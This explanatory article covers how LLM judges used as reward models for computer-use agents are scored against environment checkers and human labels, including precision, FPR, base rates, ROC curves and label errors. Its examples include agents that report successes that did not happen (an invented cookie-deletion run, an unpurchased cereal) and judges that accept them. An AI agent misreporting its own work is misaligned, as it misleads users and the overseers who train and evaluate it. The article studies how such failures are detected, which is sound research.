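# Measuring how well reward models judge AI agents: precision, recall and false positive rates against environment outcomes

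## What does it mean to check a reward model against the environment?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions. A computer-use agent operates a browser, phone or desktop through the same screen a person would use. It receives a screenshot, clicks or types, receives the next screenshot, and continues until it reports that the task is finished. In much current agent research, a second model then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the agent succeeded. Researchers call this second model a reward model when its judgments are used to train the agent. Checking a reward model against the environment means comparing its judgments with what happened on the machine or website, such as whether the file changed, the order went through or the setting took effect.

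### One task, two verdicts

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks that run inside virtual machines. In one task, the user wants to remove any cookies that Amazon has saved. A configuration file first puts the machine into a known starting state. The agent then sees the screen (or a text listing of its buttons and fields) and sends mouse and keyboard commands. The attempt ends when the agent signals that the task is done or cannot be done, or when it runs out of steps.

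Suppose the agent opens Chrome's history page instead of its cookie settings, searches for "amazon", selects every entry and deletes them all. The page now shows no results. The agent writes that it has removed Amazon's data, then stops. A *trajectory* is the full record of an attempt like this, including the instruction, every screenshot, action and stated reason, and the final state.

OSWorld's *environment checker* for this task is a short program that fetches the browser's cookie data and tests whether the cookies for .amazon.com are gone. They are still there, so the attempt scores 0. What the agent wrote during the attempt does not affect the score.

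The *judge* receives only the trajectory. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models as judges under the same protocol. Each model received the instruction, the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions, and replied with a brief justification followed by SUCCESS or FAIL. The prompt included a warning that the action history may claim a success that never happened. A judge could still easily pass the cookie run, because the last screens show an empty list under a search for "amazon" and the agent's text reports a deletion. To reject the run, the judge would need to recognize that Chrome stores history and cookies separately and that the agent cleared only the history.

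The cookie run is invented, but researchers have recorded very similar errors. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping task in which the user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it. The judge marked the run a success on the grounds that the agent had "identified and purchased" the product. In a desktop case from *CUARewardBench* (2025), the task was to enlarge the text on the screen. The agent magnified the whole screen instead, and the judge marked that a success too. Ubuntu has a separate Large Text option, which scales text by 1.2 times, according to Ubuntu's *Change text size on the screen*.

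These errors arise because the evaluators can inspect different things. Xie and colleagues model the computer as having a full state, much of it hidden, and a stream of observations that reveal part of it. A checker can query the state, while a judge has to infer it from the observations and the agent's own account of what it did. Sometimes the observations don't show whether the agent succeeded. In another case from *CUARewardBench*, an agent correctly compressed an image to under 600KB, but no screenshot showed the file size, which a program could have read directly.

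Researchers score a judge against a *reference label* of success or failure. This label may come from a checker or from people, as it did in the cereal and text-size cases. Both make mistakes, and XLANG, the lab behind OSWorld, had to address more than 300 issues in the benchmark.

### Why use a judge at all

For the cookie task, the checker gives the better evidence and takes almost no effort to run, but writing it is slow. Xie and colleagues spent about two hours per task on the checker and another hour on the starting state. The whole benchmark took nine computer science students roughly 1,800 hours. A checker written for one task is of little use for the next, because each one checks a particular file, cookie or menu entry.

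Many tasks have no checker, and for some it would be nearly impossible to write one. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to draw a picture, where no rule can list the acceptable results. It also points out that checkers can become outdated. A program that reads an application's internal data may stop working after an update, and a stored answer to "who is the CEO of this company?" becomes wrong when the company appoints someone new. Sun and colleagues stress a different problem with stored trajectories. Once the virtual machine is gone, its state can't be inspected, so evaluators have only the record.

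The effort of writing checkers is a weaker objection than it was, because a checker no longer has to take two hours. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write Ubuntu tasks and checkers together for their training data, then filtered the output with a second model's review, a duplicate check, a compile check and a trial execution. But where no file exposes the relevant state, their pipeline uses a model's judgment instead, and automatic checker-writing doesn't help with trajectories whose environment no longer exists.

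Human labelling avoids some of these problems but has a worse one, which is that it doesn't scale. Labelling OSReward's 1,019 trajectories took about 800 hours, with three independent annotators for each trajectory and senior review of disagreements. The same paper describes a modest reinforcement learning run that requires 51,200 verdicts (200 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks). At the same rate, human labelling would take about 40,000 hours.

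People often combine the methods. *C-World* (2026), a system for generating agent environments, uses plain programs to test whether tool calls have the right format and come in the right order. It then takes a majority vote of three models on whether the agent completed the task. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks described in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), also has both deterministic and judge-based graders.

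### Kinds of judge

A *prompted* judge is a general-purpose model given written instructions for judging, while a *trained* judge has had its parameters adjusted for the task. Cost is a major reason to train one. Sun and colleagues estimate that those 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 and about $68 from their own small model, OS-Shepherd-9B.

However, a judge can be trained on other models' judgments instead of environment outcomes. OS-Shepherd learned from about 97,000 example judgments labeled by other judges. Sun and colleagues kept a trajectory only when several strong models nearly all agreed on it. Wan and colleagues also trained their 9-billion-parameter judge to imitate larger models, but for reinforcement learning they added a small component fitted on about 1,000 attempts labeled by a checker.

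Judges also differ in how much of the trajectory they read, which matters more as tasks get longer. An average OSWorld task took fewer than 30 agent steps, while *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports an average above 250 for the newer benchmark. Sun and colleagues cut the visual record to the last five screenshots. Wan and colleagues turn each step into a few lines of text, and a model requests individual screenshots when the text leaves something unclear. They didn't supply every image because, in a test with one small model, verdicts got worse as they added screenshots from the same run, even though the decisive screenshot was always included.

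A judge may output a yes or no, or a score. NNetNav, one of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested, rates a trajectory from 1 to 5, with the threshold for success at 4. Wan and colleagues have their judge rate seven aspects of a run, such as progress and the reliability of the evidence, then combine the ratings into one number. They use that number directly in training and apply a threshold only when they need a verdict. The judge in *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) returns both a success label and a progress score between 0 and 1, but only the label is used as a reward. A score can rank two failed attempts, which a yes or no cannot. But someone has to set a threshold before a judge's scores can be counted as right or wrong.

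A judge can evaluate the whole attempt or its individual steps. An *outcome* judge gives one verdict on the whole attempt. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) defines it as a function that takes an instruction and a completed trajectory and returns 0 or 1. A *process* judge evaluates the steps. In CUARewardBench, a step counts as correct if it raises the probability that the attempt will succeed, so a step can be correct in a failed run or incorrect in a successful one. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends judging process and outcome separately because the environment can block an agent that does everything properly. For example, an agent that searches competently for a table at a fully booked restaurant has executed well even though the user doesn't get a table. The paper judges the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider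 the task done. A checker that inspects the final state can directly test a verdict on the outcome, but not verdicts on individual steps. From here on, "judge" means an outcome judge.

### What people do with a verdict

Lù and colleagues name three uses for a judge. One is scoring agents. An agent attempts a set of tasks, and its reported success rate is the share of attempts the judge accepts. The judge's errors can cancel out in this rate, because accepting a failed attempt offsets rejecting a successful one.

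Developers also use the judge to filter trajectories for fine-tuning. They let an agent attempt many tasks, keep the attempts that the judge accepts, and train a model to imitate them. False positives and false negatives don't cancel out here, because each accepted failure becomes an example to copy, while each rejected success makes the dataset slightly smaller.

The third use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The agent model being trained, called the *policy*, attempts a task, and the judge's verdict becomes a number. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make behaviour that earned high numbers more likely, and the updated policy makes new attempts. The trajectories therefore keep changing in response to the judge, whereas someone can inspect a filtered dataset before training begins.

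Much of the work on computer-use agents does this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, eight in Wan and colleagues' experiments, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group average. It makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely, and every step of an attempt shares the credit or blame. Only differences within the group count, so adding the same amount to all eight rewards changes nothing. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the comparison.

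Suppose an agent attempts the cookie task eight times. Two attempts delete the cookies, and the judge accepts both. A third deletes the browsing history instead, and the judge wrongly accepts it. The judge correctly rejects the other five. The three accepted attempts get the same above-average reward, so the algorithm reinforces deleting the history as strongly as it does either correct solution.

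### Matching verdicts to outcomes

The basic test of a judge is to run it on trajectories whose outcomes are known, without showing it the reference labels, and compare its verdicts with those labels. The judge is correct when it accepts a success or rejects a failure. Accepting a failure is a *false positive*, and rejecting a success is a *false negative*.

The published results in CUARewardBench are detailed enough to rebuild these counts for its best single judge, the open model GLM-4.5V, on 272 desktop trajectories that people had labelled:

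| Reference label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 107 | 32 (false negatives) | 139 |
| Failure | 22 (false positives) | 111 | 133 |
| Total | 129 | 143 | 272 |

Each verdict has to be compared with the outcome of the same trajectory, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can offset each other in the totals. This judge accepted 129 attempts (47%), close to the 139 (51%) that succeeded, but it was wrong on 54 trajectories, a fifth of the set.

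The judge and the reference label must also use the same definition of success. OSWorld includes 30 infeasible tasks, on which an agent earns full marks by recognizing that the task cannot be done. Sun and colleagues' prompt requires a FAIL whenever an outside obstacle makes the task impossible, even if the agent behaved sensibly. It also requires a FAIL when the agent gives a correct answer from memory instead of finding it in the environment, whereas a checker that compares only the answer would pass it. Such disagreements would appear in the table as judge errors, though they come from different definitions of success. CUARewardBench excludes OSWorld's infeasible tasks.

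Smaller choices also affect the counts. OSWorld's checkers can award partial credit, so researchers must decide how much credit counts as success. Some judges occasionally return no usable verdict. Sun and colleagues count those cases as errors when computing overall accuracy, but exclude them from the calculation of how many successes and failures a judge recognizes.

The procedure goes back at least to 2024, when Pan and colleagues compared four judges with the checkers of WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents. Lù and colleagues report that the best of the four agreed with the checkers on 80.6% of trajectories. Any such test needs tasks with a checker or a human label, but judges are needed mainly for tasks with neither, so error rates measured on the first group have to serve as estimates for the second.

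Most researchers run the comparison once, on a fixed collection of trajectories. Wan and colleagues also ran it during training, on OSWorld tasks that already had checkers. They scored each new attempt with both the checker and the reward model that the policy was learning from, so they could track the gap between the two as the policy changed.

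## Which numbers describe a judge's errors?

Nearly every number reported about a judge comes from four counts like those in the GLM-4.5V table above: true positives (TP, the 107 correct acceptances), true negatives (TN, the 111 correct rejections), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The metrics differ mainly in their denominators, which matters because some of the denominators depend on how often the agent succeeds.

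### The metrics

| Metric | Formula | Question | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | What share of all verdicts are right? | 80.1% |
| Recall (TPR, sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of successes does the judge accept? | 77.0% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | What share of successes does it reject? | 23.0% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of failures does it accept? | 16.5% |
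| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) | What share of failures does it reject? | 83.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | When it accepts, how often is it right? | 82.9% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | When it rejects, how often is it right? | 77.6% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How good are precision and recall together? | 79.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | How accurate would it be on an even mix of successes and failures? | 80.2% |
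| Youden's index (J) | TPR − FPR | How much more often does it accept a success than a failure? | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | How far does it agree with the labels beyond chance? | 0.60 |

Recall depends only on the successful runs in the test set and the FPR only on the failed ones, so removing every failed run would leave recall unchanged. Precision is calculated over the runs the judge accepted and NPV over those it rejected, so both successes and failures affect them.

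Recall means little without the FPR. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, made faulty copies of correct runs on a simulated customer-support desk, then asked judges to flag the faulty ones. Here a "positive" is a fault, the reverse of the convention used above. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it could not have detected the faults because none of them changed the reply. It flagged the clean originals exactly as often, so the difference between the two rates was zero, as J would be for a judge that guesses.

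F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. It leaves out true negatives. A judge that accepted all 272 CUARewardBench trajectories would get an F1 of 68% and a J of 0.

Kappa measures how far agreement between verdicts and labels exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the GLM-4.5V judge's 47% acceptance rate and the 51% base rate, unrelated verdicts and labels would agree about 50% of the time. They actually agreed 80% of the time, so kappa is 0.60.

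Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so the two always rank judges in the same order (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*).

### Share of failures or share of acceptances?

The FPR is easy to confuse with the *false discovery rate*. The FPR is the number of false positives divided by the number of failures, whereas the false discovery rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of acceptances, which equals 1 minus precision.

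The same wrong acceptances can give very different error rates, depending on the total they are divided by. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several judges on 292 web trajectories from AgentRewardBench, of which 32% were successes. A small model called Kev-4B had a precision of 65.3% and a recall of 88.0%. The only counts that fit these percentages are 92 successes, of which it accepted 81, and 200 failures, of which it accepted 43. Those 43 wrong acceptances are 35% of all acceptances, 21.5% of the failures (the false positive rate) and 15% of all trajectories.

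Published work sometimes confuses these rates. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a second expert reviewed 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and disagreed with 8 of the labels. The paper reports this as an FPR of about 0.27, but it is a false discovery rate because all 30 trajectories had a success label. Calculating an FPR would require knowing how many failures the annotators had correctly labelled as failures. Lù and colleagues make a related mistake when they say that precision below 70% means 30% of trajectories are wrongly marked successful. The 30% applies only to the trajectories that the judge accepted.

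Abstentions cause a similar problem. *CUARewardBench* tested an ensemble that returns a verdict only when three judges agree. Its published rates imply that it accepted 79 successes and 9 failures, rejected 84 failures and 6 successes, and gave no verdict on the other 94 trajectories. It accepted 9 of the 133 failures, so its FPR is 7%. The paper reports a specificity of 63.2%, which is the 84 rejected failures divided by all 133. Subtracting that from 100% gives 37% instead of 7%, because it counts abstentions on failures as acceptances. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting every abstention as a rejection, which gives the correct FPR but lowers recall.

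### Why precision falls when successes are rare

Suppose an agent makes N attempts and a share b of them succeed, so b is the base rate. There are b × N successes, and the judge accepts a share TPR of them. There are (1 − b) × N failures, and it accepts a share FPR of those. Precision is the first group of acceptances divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

precision = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

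Take a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and let it read 1,000 trajectories from each of three agents:

| Base rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Precision | NPV | F1 | Kappa | Accuracy | Accuracy if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 90% | 80% |
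| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 90% | 95% |

The judge is the same in every row, with a J of 0.8, but for the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, two out of three acceptances are wrong. Accuracy doesn't reflect this, staying at 90% because this judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. For other judges, overall accuracy moves toward the accuracy on whichever class is larger.

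A program that rejected everything would have 95% accuracy at the lowest base rate, five points higher than the judge. Its recall and J would be 0, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its precision would be undefined because it never accepts anything. This is a hazard on test sets with many failures. In OSReward's hard subset, 70% of the trajectories are failures, and Sun and colleagues note that always answering FAIL there would match the accuracy of the best judge they tested.

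The formula is easier to use in odds. The odds that an acceptance is correct equal the agent's odds of success multiplied by TPR / FPR, which is 9 for this judge. At a 5% base rate, the agent's odds of success are 1 to 19, so the judge makes 9 correct acceptances for every 19 wrong ones, a precision of 0.32. Better recall would barely help, because even a TPR of 1 would raise precision only to 0.34. To get precision back to 0.90 with the same recall, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.5%, a nineteenth of its current rate.

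When faults are this rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can also change precision a lot. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged none of 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, the judge's precision would be 1.00 at a false positive rate of zero and 0.55 at 3.6%.

*VeriCUA* contains a real example of the base-rate effect. It applied a simple judge to attempts on two desktop benchmarks, showing the judge only the instruction and the final screenshot. The agent succeeded on 44.3% of tasks in OSWorld and 23.7% in ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software. The judge's accuracy was similar on both (73.4% and 71.6%), and its FPR was slightly lower on ScienceBoard (24.8% against 27.9%). Yet its precision fell from 68.2% to 42.9%. Recall also fell, from 75% to 60%, but the lower base rate accounts for most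 of the drop in precision. With OSWorld's recall and FPR, that change alone would have cut precision to 45.5%.

Precision measured on a balanced test set does not apply to a policy that mostly fails. Most of the test sets are fairly balanced, some by design. *CUARewardBench* aimed for similar numbers of successes and failures and left out tasks that no agent had solved. The 82.9% precision it reports for GLM-4.5V is for that mix. With the same TPR and FPR, precision would be 54% for an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time. It would be 20% for one that succeeds on one attempt in twenty, so four out of five rewards would go to failed attempts.

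### When TPR and FPR carry over

TPR and FPR avoid this problem, because adding more failures of the same kind doesn't change the share that a judge accepts. But the FPR can change if the mix of failures changes, because it is an average over all the ways of failing in the test set, weighted by how common each one is.

Suppose the example judge accepts 5% of obvious failures, such as runs that end on an error page, and 30% of subtle ones, such as runs that skip one detail of the instruction. If 80% of failures are obvious, its FPR is 10%. A stronger agent might make fewer obvious mistakes. If only 40% of its failures are obvious, the same judge's FPR rises to 20%, and its precision at a 20% base rate drops from 0.69 to 0.53.

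The published evidence suggests that shifts of this size are realistic. In OSReward, the FPR of Claude Opus 4.8 was 11% on the full set and 30% on the hard subset. Recall can shift even more. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, without rerunning it. The judges' recall was between 84% and 88% on the shortest third of trajectories, and between 18% and 48% on runs that were longest or hit the step limit. Long runs may differ in other ways, and the paper says these figures don't show that length itself causes the drop. Whatever the cause, a judge's recall could be much lower than the published figure when it is reused on an agent that needs more steps to succeed.

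A common correction uses a judge's known TPR and FPR to estimate an agent's true success rate as (share accepted − FPR) / J. When the example judge accepts 14% of attempts, the formula gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.8, or 5%, which is the agent's true success rate. But if the agent's failures are subtler and the judge's FPR on them is really 20%, the judge accepts 23.5% of attempts, and the correction with the old FPR gives 17% instead of 5%. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction could be off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

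TPR and FPR are still better than precision for applying results from one agent to another, because they change only with the mix of cases, while precision also changes with the base rate.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

When a judge returns a score, the table of counts depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold can make the judge accept more successful runs and more failed ones, so recall and the FPR both rise or stay the same.

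The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the TPR against the FPR for every threshold, from the bottom left corner, where the judge rejects everything, to the top right, where it accepts everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these corners, and J is the vertical distance from that diagonal up to a point on the curve.

Two judges can differ greatly in strictness at the same threshold. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Kev-4B had a recall (TPR) of 88% and an FPR of 21.5% at a threshold of 0.5. Jev 1.14, a related model, was much stricter at 0.5, with a recall of 53.3% and a precision of 87.5%, which implies an FPR of 3.5%. Kev-4B has higher F1 and J but lower precision. A comparison at 0.5 therefore depends as much on where each model's scores fall as on how well it separates successes from failures. The paper recommends choosing the threshold for the intended use.

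Many judges return only a yes or no, which gives a single point instead of a curve. Changing the prompt can act much like moving a threshold. GLM-4.5V had a TPR of 77.0% and an FPR of 16.5% with the prompt used for the counts above. *CUARewardBench* also tested a looser prompt, which raised the TPR to 92.8% and the FPR to 29.3%. The stricter prompt gives better precision (82.9% against 76.8%), but the looser one gives better accuracy, NPV and J. Either version can rank as the benchmark's best single judge, depending on the metric.

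The *area under the ROC curve* summarizes a judge's performance across all thresholds in one number. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The area doesn't depend on the base rate or require choosing a threshold.

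But averaging over all thresholds includes many that no one would use, and this can hide poor behaviour at low FPR. Consider two invented judges:

- A *gullible* judge gives its very highest scores to a tenth of the failures, perhaps those where the agent confidently claims to have finished. It ranks every success above the remaining failures.
- A *hesitant* judge ranks 80% of the successes above every failure. It can't tell the other 20% from failures, and its scores for them are random.

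The hesitant judge and the gullible judge both have an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. On 1,000 attempts with a 5% base rate, the hesitant judge can accept 40 of the 50 successes and no failures. The gullible judge has to accept 95 failures before it accepts any successes, so its precision is at most about 0.34. Youden's J would still favor the gullible judge, which reaches 0.90, over the hesitant one, which reaches only about 0.80. When judges reward a policy that mostly fails, the left edge of the curve matters most, because the false positive rate is low there. A study that reports only the area doesn't show that part of the curve.

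The low-FPR end also becomes more important as an agent makes more attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses systems that generate several candidate answers and use a verifier to pick one. An imperfect verifier does almost as well as one with no false positives when there are few candidates, but its success rate levels off as the number of candidates grows.

Suppose an agent with a 5% success rate makes independent attempts at a task and submits the first one that the example judge accepts. If it is allowed one attempt, it submits a correct result 4.5% of the time, the same as with a judge that has equal recall and an FPR of zero. With up to ten attempts, it submits a correct result 25% of the time with the example judge and 37% with the zero-FPR judge. With up to a hundred, the rates are 32% and 99%. More attempts can't raise the example judge's rate above 32%, which is its precision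 at that base rate.

### Why studies choose different metrics

Lù and colleagues put precision first in AgentRewardBench, mainly because false positives do damage when developers fine-tune on accepted trajectories. They argue that false positives also add noise to reinforcement learning, because accepted runs supply the main signal for many algorithms. They treat recall and F1 as secondary because rejecting good runs mostly wastes samples.

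*CUARewardBench* also argues that reliable rewards matter more than sample efficiency, because a developer can make up for lost samples by collecting more. But it adds NPV as a second main metric, because rejected attempts also change the policy in reinforcement learning. A wrongly rejected success teaches the policy to avoid something that worked. Adding NPV is sensible for a balanced test set, but NPV gives very little information when most attempts fail. If 5% of attempts succeed, a program that rejects everything has an NPV of 95%.

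In OSReward, Sun and colleagues report accuracy along with recall on each class, meaning the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it catches (specificity, or 1 minus the FPR). They do this to show which way a judge errs, since a lenient judge and a strict one can be equally accurate. They also report balanced accuracy because an uneven mix of successes and failures can't inflate it. Accuracy and balanced accuracy differ little on a nearly even set. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), whose trajectories are 53% successes, notes that its two figures are close.

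*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* relies on kappa because it treats the judge as one more annotator, comparing the judge's agreement with people to the people's agreement with each other. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to choose judges because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known, and because kappa can drop sharply when one class is rare, as in the base-rate table above. Their objection is weaker when the reference labels come from people who disagree with each other. Kappa is still a poor measure of false positives, and the verifier paper paired it with a limit on the FPR. An AI agent revising the judge's prompts and code was told to raise kappa without raising the FPR, and the system automatically undid any change that broke this rule.

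Collot and colleagues argue for J for a different reason: they want to compare models. If a share x of an agent's attempts succeed, the judge accepts TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) of them, so it multiplies the difference between any two agents' success rates by J. With the example judge, agents that succeed 50% and 20% of the time appear to succeed 50% and 26% of the time, so a gap of 30 points becomes 24. In 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best. The figure was 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, a limitation Collot and colleagues acknowledge.

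That argument supports using J to rank agents, but not to choose a reward, because one point of FPR lowers J as much as one point of lost recall, whatever the base rate. In one of the paper's examples, 200 of 1,000 cases are positive. One judge accepts 50 positives and 20 negatives, and the other accepts 40 positives and no negatives. The first judge has the higher J, 0.225 to 0.20. If the positives were successful agent runs, a developer collecting training data would probably prefer 40 clean examples to 70 that include 20 failures.

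No single metric suits every use, so the most useful thing a study can publish is the four counts. Where a paper gives only precision and recall, a reader who knows the base rate can still recover the missing error rate:

FPR = recall × (b / (1 − b)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

You can calculate a judge's FPR from its precision and recall only if you also know the base rate of success. A judge with 70% precision and 80% recall accepts 34% of failed attempts if half the attempts in the test set succeeded, but under 4% if only a tenth did.

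## How far can the reference labels be trusted?

The rates in the previous section count every mismatch between a verdict and a reference label as the judge's error, even when the label is wrong. Checkers and human annotators both produce enough wrong labels to move a measured false positive rate by several percentage points, which can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

### How checkers go wrong

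A checker can reject a correct solution that its author didn't foresee. Lù and colleagues give the example of a WebArena question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker requires an exact match with the park's name, so it rejects a full sentence saying that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, found similar problems in OSWorld 2.0. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent arranges a meeting by email and calendar. A minor difference in formatting or timing gives the agent a zero, the same score as doing nothing. In another task, the agent compiles a checklist from ten files, and the checker compares the result once with a reference file. A leading model scores 0 and two weaker models score 1. Shi and colleagues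 blame the checker, but a strong model can also fail a task that weaker ones complete.

Checkers also accept wrong solutions, because they test only what someone thought to write down. Shi and colleagues studied 603 checkers that coding models had written for office tasks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then took the finished documents for 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each, an error that would make the document useless in practice. Twenty-five of the 38 checkers still gave full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the total score by at most 10.7%, because the number was only one item in a weighted average. A developer who accepted any score above 0.85 would therefore have accepted all 38 documents.

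This result shows that a checker can score the reference answer correctly and still miss serious errors. It isn't an error rate for published benchmarks, because the tasks came from Scale AI's own training data. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in better graders.

Reference labels can also miss side effects. OSWorld's cookie checker tests whether Amazon's cookies are gone. An agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass, even though it had also signed the user out of other sites.

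An outdated checker can fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. If it stores the name of a company's former CEO, an agent that looks up the current name fails the check, while one that repeats the old name from its training data passes.

### How often checkers are wrong

AgentRewardBench provides the most detailed evidence, because experts labelled trajectories that the benchmarks' own checkers had also scored. Lù and colleagues found that the checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% against the expert labels. These are the counts implied by the published percentages:

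| Task set | Successes, according to experts | Of these, accepted by the checker (recall) | All runs accepted by the checker | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena (basic tasks in workplace software) | 37 | 34 (91.9%) | 34 | 100% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images) | 79 | 46 (58.2%) | 54 | 85.2% |
| WebArena | 119 | 64 (53.8%) | 81 | 79.0% |
| WorkArena++ (harder workplace tasks) | 52 | 20 (38.5%) | 24 | 83.3% |
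| AssistantBench (questions about live websites) | 8 | 1 (12.5%) | 4 | 25.0% |
| All | 295 | 165 (55.9%) | 197 | 83.8% |

The checkers rejected 909 of the test set's 1,106 trajectories. The experts considered 130 of those 909 successful, so about one in seven of the checkers' failure labels was wrong. The checkers accepted only 32 of the 811 trajectories that the experts considered failures, or 4%.

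The errors also affect some agents more than others. On WebArena, GPT-4o's success rate was 25.6% according to the checkers and 42.3% according to the experts. For Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 29.5% and 33.3%. Qwen2.5-VL therefore ranked above GPT-4o by the checkers' labels but below it by the experts' labels.

Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on about 1,000 trajectories from OmniGUIRewardBench, a test set whose labels come from checkers. The judge and the checkers disagreed on 71 trajectories. A person reviewed all 71 without knowing which verdict came from which source, and agreed with the judge on 48 and with the checker on 23. Scoring the judge against the checkers would therefore have counted 71 judge errors, but the reviewer found only 23. The 48 checker errors are nearly 5% of the set, and the true number could be higher because Wan and colleagues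 report no review of the roughly 930 trajectories on which the judge and the checkers agreed.

Other comparisons show much more disagreement. In a pilot study for OSReward, Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' checkers on about a quarter of desktop verdicts. Agreement was higher on web tasks and approached 90% on mobile tasks. They attribute the desktop gap to lenient judges that accept failed runs, especially long ones and those in domains where success is hard to verify. But judges would also accept runs that the checkers reject if the checkers were rejecting valid solutions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers are imperfect and that the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement figures. A blind review of the desktop disagreements would be needed to determine how many are judge errors.

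### How far people agree

Human annotators can recognize an unexpected solution, but they often disagree with each other. Lù and colleagues had a second annotator label GPT-4o's WebArena runs, and the two sets of labels matched 89.3% of the time. Three people labelled each trajectory in OSReward, and Sun and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports that pairs of contracted annotators agreed on the outcomes of 103 web trajectories 79.6% of the time. The trajectories differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show which team was more careful.

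Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong. If they make mistakes independently and equally often, 89% agreement means that each is wrong about 6% of the time, and 80% agreement means about 11%. But a detail that one annotator misses in a long agent run is easy for another to miss too, and shared mistakes like this make the true error rates higher than these estimates.

More review helps, but it can still miss errors. Sun and colleagues sent the 282 trajectories on which their annotators disagreed to senior reviewers, but later re-examined 373 candidates for OSReward's hard subset and found another 18 wrong labels.

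Labels can also change when annotators see the judge's answer. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, annotators first labelled 106 trajectories on their own. They then saw the verdict and reasoning of the paper's own judge and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 outcome labels, about one in six, and 33 of the changes were toward the judge's verdict. The judge's measured false negative rate fell from 62% to 35%, although the judge hadn't changed.

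Some of these changes were real corrections. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the filtered results. But the experiment can't separate corrections like this from deference to a confident explanation. The paper's main comparison of its own judge with two rivals on these trajectories uses labels collected after annotators had seen its judge's verdicts, which probably favours that judge.

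### When the definition of success differs

Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. Suppose an agent buys the right product but also adds a warranty that the user didn't ask for. Lù and colleagues label side effects separately from success, so the run could count as a success with a side effect. Sun and colleagues also count such a run as a success, but give it a low score on a separate scale for following the user's intent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* counts it as a failure.

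No project is stricter than the others on every criterion. The verifier paper is strict about side effects but allows small deviations if the user's main goal is met, such as rounding $5.95 to $6 or booking a table through a different website. OSReward is more lenient about side effects but rejects a correct answer that the agent gave from memory.

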